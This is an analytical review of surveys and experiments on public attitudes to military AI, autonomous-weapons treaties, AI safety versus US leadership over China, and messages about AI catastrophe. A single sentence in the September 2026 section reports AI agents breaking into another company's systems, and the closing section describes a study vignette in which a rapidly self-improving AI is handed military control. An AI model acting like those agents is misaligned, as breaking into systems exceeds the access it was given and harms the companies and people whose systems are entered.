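*Beyond Killer Robots*, by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, found that people who worried more about AI wanted more of it in the army, the opposite of the study's preregistered prediction. In January 2026, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people for the study in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

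Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The mildest was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The researchers combined the six ratings into one measure of support for military AI and estimated how it varied with each attitude, holding the others constant.

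Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support, compared with 0.45 for each point of perceived benefit and 0.17 for each point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force. Two people at opposite ends of the risk scale, but alike on everything else in the model, would therefore differ in support by only about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

One explanation the researchers offer is that people reason as in a security dilemma. Someone who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous, and expects other states to build it into their armies, may conclude that her own country needs it too. Another explanation is that high ratings of risk partly reflect how important people think AI is. Someone who expects AI to transform everything may call it risky, beneficial and militarily useful at once. The researchers say they can't distinguish between these explanations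 with a survey taken at a single point in time.

The correlation can't show that fear causes support, because it would also appear if support raised fear. For example, a man might come to favour military AI after watching drones change the war in Ukraine, and then give AI a higher risk score than he would have a year earlier because he has seen what it can do. A third factor could also raise both. Reading a lot of military news might make someone more worried about AI and more convinced that armies need it, and reducing the worry would then leave the support unchanged. Statistical controls help only with the influences that researchers have thought of and measured well, and this survey didn't measure attention to AI directly.

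The risk questions fit poorly with an explanation based on the security dilemma, because none of them is about a foreign army. Respondents rated the chance that AI would cause mass unemployment, take control of people's lives away from them, help parties manipulate voters or threaten humanity's existence. Perceived risk was also more strongly related to support for the fully autonomous lethal system (a standardised coefficient of 0.19) than to support for the six uses together (0.13). It is hard to see why fear of losing control to machines would make somebody keener on the one weapon that no human controls.

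Response habits may explain part of the link between worry about AI and support for its military uses. Some people choose high numbers on any seven-point scale, so they appear both more worried and more supportive. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive, again contrary to the researchers' prediction, and the same habit would produce that result.

An exploratory analysis of the survey found no clear association between trust in China and support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. Americans who trusted the United States to behave responsibly were slightly more supportive. News of a Chinese weapon could still change American opinion, since people who trust China and people who distrust it might react to the news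 equally.

Testing whether fear causes support requires an experiment that makes some people more afraid than others, as Musk's warning may have done in the 2018 survey.

### The enemy's identity and the risk of error

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what people read about the risk that the weapon would misidentify its target. They had noticed that earlier experiments relied heavily on Americans and on terrorist targets, which might have inflated approval. The enemy's identity had no significant effect on support. Information about the risk of error did affect support, in much the same way in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

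This does not necessarily contradict the finding that foreign competition raises support, because the two experiments asked about different decisions. DiGiuseppe and colleagues asked whether to develop a weapon and varied who else was building it, while Rosendorf and colleagues asked about using a weapon and varied the opponent. Both of the opponents in the second experiment, an aggressive state and a terrorist group, were already enemies, so respondents had a reason to fight either one and only had to consider which weapon to use. Rosendorf and colleagues did not tell respondents that the aggressive state had autonomous weapons, so concern about what rivals were building would not necessarily raise support more against the state than against the terrorists.

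The result suggests that hostility alone doesn't make people more willing to use autonomous weapons, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. The national-security frame also includes a claim about what the adversary's AI can do, and this experiment didn't test the effect of that claim.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier study of 999 Americans by Rosendorf and others, supports the result on errors. Participants read one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but opinion shifted quickly and substantially in its favour when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. A statement that military commanders would be responsible for any civilian deaths made no detectable difference.

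So opposition to these weapons seems to rest largely on the belief that they make more mistakes than people do. A shared-risk frame about accidents would appeal to that belief, but evidence that the machines had improved could weaken its effect. The findings also answer part of Carpenter's complaint, since information about malfunctions changes people's views as she expected, though so does information that the machine is the safer choice.

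### A treaty after arguments on both sides

All these experiments gave respondents one message at a time, but in a real debate over a treaty, someone would reply. Surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation give respondents a briefing, then arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from each side of the debate review the text. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* documents, question by question, a survey of this kind that 1,202 adults completed between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

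Its last proposal was an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. AI could still find and lock onto a target, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. A UN agency would inspect members' weapons, and countries outside the treaty would come under pressure to adopt the ban too. The briefing explained why militaries want such weapons and warned that the weapons might fire on civilians. Respondents then rated four arguments in this order.

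| Argument | Found it convincing |
|---|---|
| For: weapons that operate alone are too risky, and a swarm of drones could kill thousands in a city | 81% |
| Against: AI is more accurate and keeps soldiers safe, and countries that refuse or violate the treaty would gain an advantage | 60% |
| Against: existing treaties already ban indiscriminate weapons | 64% |
| For: nobody will know how the weapons behave in war until armies deploy them | 74% |

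After all this, 74% favoured working with other nations towards the treaty and 26% opposed it. Support was 75% among Republicans, 77% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

The exercise tests whether people still support the treaty after reading the kind of objections they would hear in public. Respondents had read that the United States might restrict itself while other countries cheated, and three-quarters still wanted the treaty. Since 81% found the first argument for the ban convincing and 60% found the first argument against it convincing, at least 41% must have found both convincing. Many people evidently found the warning about violators, or another point presented with it, convincing and favoured the treaty anyway.

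The qualification is needed because the warning appeared in the same paragraph as claims about accuracy, civilian casualties and soldiers' safety. A respondent who called the paragraph convincing may have been thinking only of soldiers' safety. Such a rating also doesn't measure whether the paragraph changed anyone's mind, because people tend to find arguments convincing when they already agree with them.

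The exercise can't show how the arguments affected support, because everyone read all four and none said beforehand whether they favoured the treaty. Support might have fallen from 85% or risen from 65%. The arguments might also have cancelled each other out or had no effect on anyone. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), support was 81% in March 2024. That figure can't serve as a baseline, because those respondents also went through a consultation survey, and 16 months of news about AI separated the two surveys.

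To measure the effect of hearing both sides, researchers would randomly assign people to read no arguments, only those in favour of a ban, only those against, or both. Comparing the last two groups would show how much of the support lost to the warning about violators returns when people also read the case for a ban. With 1,202 people, each of the four groups would have about 300, and the comparison would miss any effect smaller than about 10 points. That may be one reason consultation surveys show everybody the same text.

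The order of the arguments may also have favoured the ban. Each side had two, but the case for the ban came first and last. By then, respondents had spent most of a 20-minute survey reading about biased algorithms, deepfakes and wrongful denials of insurance, which probably lowered their opinion of autonomous machines. They came from online panels that people choose to join, and the response rate was 7.9%. The published results list refusals and "don't know" answers to the final question at 0%, whereas 13% of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion on developing the weapons. Some of the 74% may therefore have been leaning rather than convinced. On a separate scale from 0 to 10, 66% rated the treaty above the midpoint, and another 18% chose the midpoint itself, which the survey labelled "just tolerable".

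A majority in Gallup's survey would have their country build AI weapons if other countries did, and a larger majority, 74%, in the Maryland survey supported a ban for all countries. One person can consistently hold both views if she wants her country to do what the others do. Gallup asked about a world in which other countries had built the weapons, while the Maryland researchers asked about one in which most would accept inspections. Such a preference also fits DiGiuseppe and colleagues' finding that foreign competition raises support for the weapons without reducing support for limits.

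The difficult case is a treaty that China or Russia refuses to sign. The Maryland text made this case easier to accept by saying that countries outside the treaty would be pressured, and it didn't name any country that might stay out. Gallup also found majorities for multilateral cooperation in developing AI, but its questions were about working with allies, which is compatible with racing against everyone else. An experiment that randomly varied whether China had agreed to join would show how much support for a ban depends on China's participation.

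## Poll questions that set AI safety against staying ahead of China

Two recent polls on American leadership in AI asked different questions, so their findings could both be true of the same people, even though they seem to conflict. In the spring of 2025, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, asked how much people valued that leadership, and 72% of respondents rated it at 6 or more out of 10. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. A year later, Swartz's polling company, Change Research, asked whether voters would risk that leadership for something else. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that most would rather have stricter rules, even if the rules might hand the lead to China.

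### How much people value leading

RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was "that the United States be the world leader in AI development and use", from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), and 37% gave it a 10. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". It was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and not too or not at all important to 22%.

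These answers are more alike than RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% suggest. RAND's figure includes everyone who answered above the midpoint, even the 15% who chose 6 or 7 and might have told Pew that leadership was "somewhat" important. Counting only the 9s and 10s lowers RAND's figure to just under 45%, while adding the "somewhat" answers raises Pew's to 77%. The two scales don't line up exactly, and the surveys were more than a year apart, but both suggest that around two in five Americans care a great deal about leading in AI and perhaps 15% to 22% care little.

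A high rating doesn't make something a top priority, because people can rate everything highly. The same respondents also rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems for safety. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 48% gave monitoring a 10 and 78% gave it at least a 6. Monitoring therefore rated somewhat higher than leadership on a similar scale, so RAND could have written the opposite headline from the same survey.

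The Human Artistry Campaign did choose that kind of headline. It is a coalition of organisations for actors, musicians, writers and other creative workers, whose jobs AI threatens. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that more people in the campaign's poll supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. This comparison ranks separate opinions by popularity, so it doesn't measure how many people would give up the lead to get the guardrails.

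### What people accept when they choose caution

The result of a trade-off question depends on what each option includes. Most of the published examples come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME. In AIPI's *New Polling* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network used the institute's results to call for "AI legislation now". By contrast, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project connected with Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, warns that limits on American AI may let China take the lead. The warning appears in the summary accompanying *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*, which reports a May 2024 poll. Change Research, a commercial pollster, gains from the publicity because it offers its full data through a sign-up portal.

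The table shows what people accepted by choosing caution in four of these questions, including one from AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Poll | The cautious option | Where rivalry comes in | Chose caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2024, in TIME | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | In both options | 75% of each party |
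| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government review of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | In the introduction, which mentions "foreign competitors" | 69% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Policies that "put limits on" AI development | Nowhere, the first time people answered | 66% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI | In the cautious option, which might cede the lead to China | A majority |

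Only Change Research linked the cautious choice to losing the lead over China, so its poll of 2,702 registered voters is the most direct evidence that people would accept that loss. Even among Republicans, more voters favoured regulation than opposed it. But the poll presented the loss only as a possibility, and many respondents may not have believed there was a lead to lose. In June 2026, only 12% of Americans told Pew Research Center that the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure. A voter who thinks China already leads gives up no lead by choosing stricter rules, so her answer doesn't show what she would choose if she thought America was ahead.

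Change Research had also found majority support for stricter rules in March 2025, but the downside it mentioned then was that American companies would become less competitive globally, so we can't treat the two polls as a trend. In the earlier survey, majorities of the same voters also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities and choose safety when they have to pick one.

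In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of respondents wanted rules for AI even if the rules slowed it down. This figure comes from *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a poll summary from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation. The result is about a choice between safety and speed, and someone could accept slower progress but still oppose falling behind China.

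### A national-security argument for caution

In 2024, AIPI asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a careful approach to AI and moving at full speed so that America would be "the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The careful option included stopping companies from releasing tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Politicians often cite national security as a reason to race, but here it was a reason for caution.

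The fast option offered no comparable protection. It would make America first, but the wording TIME published doesn't mention what a rival might do if it got there first. A voter whose main worry was China could sensibly have chosen caution to keep China from getting American tools. The 75% may therefore include many people who care about the rivalry and thought caution was the better way to handle it, so it doesn't measure how many would put safety ahead of keeping the lead.

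The security wording may also explain why the two parties gave identical answers. In June 2026 AIPI found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support limiting AI exports to adversaries (72% to 61%) and less likely to support working with other countries on shared safety standards (49% to 55%). If the 2024 question had described caution only as a way to prevent accidents, Republican support for it might have been lower. AIPI could have tested this by giving that version to a random half of its sample.

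Another question in the 2024 poll combined caution with rivalry. Half of voters wanted America to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tough testing rules. Another 23% wanted America to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option also depends on American power, since a country without a lead could hardly stop the others, and it is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to get ahead first and use the lead for safety. TIME nonetheless presented the poll as evidence that voters doubt the case for racing.

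### The same voters for safety review and strategic advantage

AIPI's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters contains two results that advocates on opposite sides could quote. One question described leaders who wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors" and officials who feared that advanced models could create national-security risks. In response, 69% preferred a focus on safety review, and 19% preferred helping companies develop AI quickly without new review requirements. On a later question, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate.

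Campaigners for slower development could quote the 69% and campaigners for racing the 71%, but the two figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% of voters must have chosen both options. Both popular options put national security above the freedom of AI companies, a similarity that the word "race" obscures, and voters may have been choosing that priority both times.

The question about foreign competitors also makes caution seem to have little downside. It doesn't present losing the country's lead as a consequence of safety review, and the option for speed doesn't mention competitors again. If voters saw the questions in the printed order, they had also just answered three about testing and reviewing AI models, one of which listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

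According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight persists across different wordings, ranging from 59% to 78% on eight questions, including the one about foreign competitors. The institute says it tested some of its wordings with split samples, in which different respondents get different versions. But the eight questions differ in the policies they describe as well as in their wording, so the range can't show how much mentioning a competitor changes support.

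Poll results can depend strongly on the alternative offered. In one survey, AIPI twice offered voters a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, in almost the same words. The ban won 63% when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation evidently wanted some rules, not necessarily a ban. A question that asks people to choose between racing and rules similarly gives no option to those who want both.

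Forced choices can also make people's opinions look firmer than they are. In April 2025 the polling company Verasight, which sponsored its own survey, asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of restricting China's access to critical technologies such as AI. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports that 43.6% were neutral, while about 40% approved and 17% disapproved. When AIPI asked about export controls in 2026, 64% supported them, 16% opposed them and 19% were unsure. AIPI gave people arguments for and against, named Russia as well as China and offered no neutral answer, any of which might have led more people to take a side.

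### A 14-point shift after two questions about China

America's New Majority Project came closest to testing whether mentioning China changes voters' views. It asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. Nineteen percent chose rapid development and 66% chose limits.

The voters then read that slowing American AI "could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader". Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose Chinese leadership in AI and 36% chose rapid development in the United States. Asked next how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, 74% said they had no trust. When they answered the original question again, support for speed had risen to 33% and support for limits had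 fallen to 50%.

The project reports that 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favour of rapid development, but that is a net figure. More than 14% may have switched to favouring rapid development while others switched away from it. Support for limits fell by 16 points, so at least 16% of respondents gave a different answer the second time.

The shift among the same 2,000 people is too large to be explained by sampling error. But no comparison group answered twice without hearing about China in between, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the warning. The repeated question began with "Now", which suggests that the earlier questions should have made a difference. Some people may have changed their answers for that reason, while others may have kept theirs to seem consistent. Voters had also just considered both that China might take the lead and that it might break an agreement,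 and we can't separate the effects of the two.

The shift was far from uniform across generations.

| Generation | Chose speed at first | Chose speed at the end | No trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 34% | 35% | 30% |
| Millennials | 25% | 33% | 65% |
| Gen X | 16% | 36% | 83% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | 89% |

The youngest voters barely changed their views, and they distrusted Beijing far less than any other generation did. About 16% of Gen Z claimed a "great deal" of trust in the Chinese Communist Party, compared with 1% of baby boomers. We would expect this pattern if a warning about China persuades only people who already distrust it. But the generations differ in many other ways, and careless answers could produce a similar pattern, because people who click at random on an online survey show no net shift and report a surprising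 amount of trust in everyone.

Party made less difference than age. Support for speed rose by 16 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, and that 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The result contrasts with the 2018 experiment, in which a nationalist message about China did not increase support for military AI. Both findings can be right, because everyone in that experiment had already read about an arms race and the policy was different. Still, the study with random assignment found no increase, which is a reason not to take the 14 points at face value.

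America's New Majority Project says in its advice on using the data that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", but that rapid development remains a minority position. Given its outlook, the group has little reason to exaggerate support for limits. Its finding that 50% still wanted limits, after two questions that encouraged the opposite view, is therefore better evidence of public caution than a similar figure from AIPI would be.

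### Distrust of China and support for an agreement

The finding that 74% of voters don't trust China to comply is probably somewhat inflated. Apart from "don't know", voters could choose only a great deal of trust, some trust or none, so anyone with a little trust had to pick some or none. The question also named the Chinese Communist Party, and voters had just read a warning about it.

The distrust is surely real, and it is mutual. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li surveyed people in the United States and China about who they trusted to govern AI. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least.

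Voters who distrust China could still support an agreement with it, because inspectors can check whether each side complies. In the University of Maryland's 2025 consultation survey, most respondents favoured a ban on lethal autonomous weapons with UN inspections, even after reading that violators would gain an advantage. America's New Majority Project asked voters whether China would comply with an agreement, but not whether they would support one with inspections.

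AIPI's 2026 question on international standards is only a partial guide to how people weigh AI safety against staying ahead of China. 55% of respondents favoured working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, and 26% were opposed. The question included opponents' claim that adversaries like China would continue "developing AI without restrictions". But the supporters' argument was about coordinating with allies, so a respondent could approve of the standards and assume that China would stay out.

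Sargent and colleagues asked RAND's respondents who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among the other options, respondents preferred partnerships, either between several countries or between government and business. The researchers note that the same public also rated American leadership highly and feared Chinese leadership.

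People who were more worried about China leading in AI were more likely to trust the American government or private firms with the technology, but their worry had no detectable relationship with choosing a multinational partnership. The second finding is mildly encouraging for cooperation, though such a partnership could consist entirely of American allies, and people could trust one to run AI systems yet still reject limits on what America builds.

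### The polls of September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed on 25 September to hold a dialogue on AI. None of the polls taken since the break-in seem to repeat an earlier question about China or American leadership word for word, so we can't say whether the break-in or the agreement changed support for racing.

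CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted between 16 and 18 September. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but people also generally wanted to slow AI development down. Very few wanted to stop it completely. These answers are compatible if China slows down too, or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. Otherwise they conflict, and the survey doesn't show which goal people would give up.

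The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, so news of the dialogue broke during the survey. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China, as they had in Pew's June survey.

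The difference in wording alone could account for the few points between that near-half and Pew's 43%, so the two polls don't establish that rivalry became slightly more important to Americans over the summer. AP-NORC listed competition with China among possible government priorities, while Pew asked about being the world's leader, and a person can want the government to compete without needing the country to lead.

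### Experiments on the terms of regulation and agreements

A conjoint experiment avoids some of the problems of a single trade-off question. Respondents choose between two hypothetical proposals with randomly selected features, and over thousands of choices researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed at innovation or safety, relied on governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally.

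Proposals aimed at safety won more often than those aimed at innovation, by 12 percentage points. This understates the preference, because the two proposals in a pair often had the same aim. If the computer chose the aims independently and with equal odds, they differed in only half the pairs, and the safety proposal won about 62% of those. That is a clear majority, but a much narrower margin than AIPI's 69% to 19%. The mix of countries may explain part of the gap, since Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety.

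International proposals beat national ones by only about three points overall, with the widest margin for military AI. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, the United States, where respondents had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national regulation. These results don't measure how people weigh safety against rivalry, because people can favor innovation for reasons unrelated to China, and the word "international" leaves open which countries would take part.

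Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, tested terms closer to those of a real agreement. In the summer of 2024 they gave 45,135 people in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India pairs of proposals for governing AI globally. They varied how many of the world's 195 countries would take part (40, 80, 120 or 160), what the proposal covered, how countries would enforce it, and whether the United States, China, the EU, the UN, or India and Brazil together had led the drafting. Respondents strongly preferred broad participation and some form of enforcement, and those in all six countries preferred the UN to lead.

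Leading the drafting of an agreement is different from signing it, however. An American might dislike an agreement written in Beijing and still insist that China join one written at the UN. Respondents also had to guess whether an agreement among 160 countries would include China. Enforcement is different from verification too, since a penalty for cheating is of little use if nobody can detect it.

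No published experiment seems to vary whether China signs an AI agreement, or whether inspectors could check that it complies. The most informative respondents in such an experiment would be the roughly three-quarters of voters who don't trust Beijing. If they supported an agreement with inspections of Chinese data centres but opposed the same agreement without inspections, they would be objecting to the risk of cheating, which negotiators can reduce. If they opposed both, better inspections wouldn't gain their support.

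## Messages about AI catastrophe and scenarios of AI crisis

Some campaigners for an AI treaty warn that AI could kill everyone, hoping that frightened people will support an agreement with China. For that to work, the warning has to make people worry, the worry has to make them want rules, and they have to want those rules to bind other countries as well as their own. Any of these steps can fail. Someone may fear extinction but doubt that governments can prevent it, or want strict American rules but no deal with China.

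Before their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk, whether it needed regulation, and whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. The last question didn't mention AI. The larger experiments on frightening messages measure only worry or support for domestic rules.

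### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three preregistered experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

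Participants in the message groups saw five news headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. A comparison group saw no headlines.

The catastrophe headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants in the third experiment still rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones.

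If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did think the immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference just missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which had a larger sample, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, well within chance. The published *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.15, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. A fall of that size is also unlikely for ratings of how probable the immediate harms were and how capable AI was of causing them.

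This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't displace worry about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the result counts against individuals being distracted, but says it doesn't settle whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two topics, even if its members worry about both.

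Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition on responsible AI development, whether participants signed a petition, and support for AI governance. Judging by the outcomes' descriptions, none concerned other countries, and the article focuses on beliefs about AI's risks and benefits. The experiments therefore show that catastrophe headlines raise worry, but they don't show whether worried people want a treaty.

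### From worry to domestic rules

In May 2024, other researchers tested whether a longer message changes support for regulation. One group of Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a second group read a matching article on its risks, and a comparison group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The risk article covered everyday subjects such as jobs, health care, surveillance and schools.

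Compared with reading only the definition, reading the risk article lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points. The benefits article raised support for development by 0.24 points and did not detectably lower support for regulation. (The researchers report the same figures, 0.67 and 0.24, for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be an error.) The risk article changed support for development about three times as much as views on regulation, perhaps because many people already wanted regulation.

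These effects are less certain than the sample of about 3,000 suggests, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group was given no article. That group had 1,330 people, against 829 readers of the benefits article and 877 of the risk article. If the researchers assigned people in equal numbers, the filter removed around a third of each article group, presumably the least patient. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because both went through the same filter. They differed by 0.91 points on development.

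A single sentence about catastrophe seems to have much less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an American experiment from before the release of ChatGPT, some participants read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, while others read that it could make people safer and solve many problems. Support for developing AI was 55% in the first group, 59% in the second and 58% among people who read neither sentence. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The experiment measured support for developing, funding and banning AI, again without reference to other countries.

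The most direct comparison of worry with support for rules comes from *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which an Oxford master's student published under her first name, Johanna. In her experiment, 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one focused on efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or no article.

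The frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two articles did. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the comparison group. Johanna also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for the agency, and the hopeful one raised it slightly more than the frightening one, but that difference was not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference between two articles of up to about 0.23 standard deviations.

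Johanna's explanation is that readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because she randomly assigned the articles but not readers' beliefs. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and each tone had only one article, so some other feature of the writing may have affected the results.

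If she is right, though, fear alone is a poor way to win support for a treaty. A frightening article could make voters who distrust Beijing more afraid without making them think a treaty is more likely to work. Support for a pause does not necessarily mean support for a treaty either, because a pause could bind only American laboratories or laboratories everywhere, and that difference would matter a great deal to a voter worried about China.

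### The messages people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about something other than extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

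Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

A message can come last in this kind of test and still have an effect, because respondents had to reject one message in every four even if all four would have moved them. Everyone saw messages from many themes and there was no comparison group, so the test measures what people believe would move them, and people are often wrong about that. It also ranks messages without measuring support for any policy.

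Three messages are a small sample of what one could say about extinction. The mental-health theme scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist, and without that line respondents would have picked the theme as best about as often as worst. One or two weak lines could have lowered the existential-risk theme's score in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate the result when they write in their summary that existential risk performs worst "across all demographics", since it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

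They explain the low score by people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of interest in dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strongest version of the first explanation, because people who read about catastrophe did become more worried, though they may not have become more willing to write to Congress.

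Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, that also guard against catastrophe. They say this is far from automatic. A national legislature could pass all of these rules by itself, so a campaign that achieved them all would not show whether the public wanted an agreement with China.

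### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, about half the audience, who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

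The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the median moved up one range.

These respondents had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk. The survey shows that attendees who stayed to answer gave higher estimates straight afterwards, but not whether the rise lasted or how the talk would affect anyone else.

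The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and 93% agreed before the talk and 96% after it. Agreement doesn't necessarily mean support for cooperation, because someone can call the danger a global priority and think the best response is for their own side to build powerful AI first. The phrase comes from the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed while their companies were competing to build more powerful AI.

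### Deciding whether to attack China

In a few very small experiments, researchers asked participants about cooperation between the United States and China after they read a frightening scenario. The reader is the American president. Advisers report that a Chinese AI system has begun improving itself rapidly, and that within days or weeks China will give it control of the country's systems, including the military. China appears to be stalling the international response. The advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike, and the reader must decide whether to order one.

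The pilot's 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI risk for years. About half read the scenario, and 38% of those ordered the strike. Everyone then estimated the chance of four events in the next 100 years.

| Event | Did not read the scenario | Read the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
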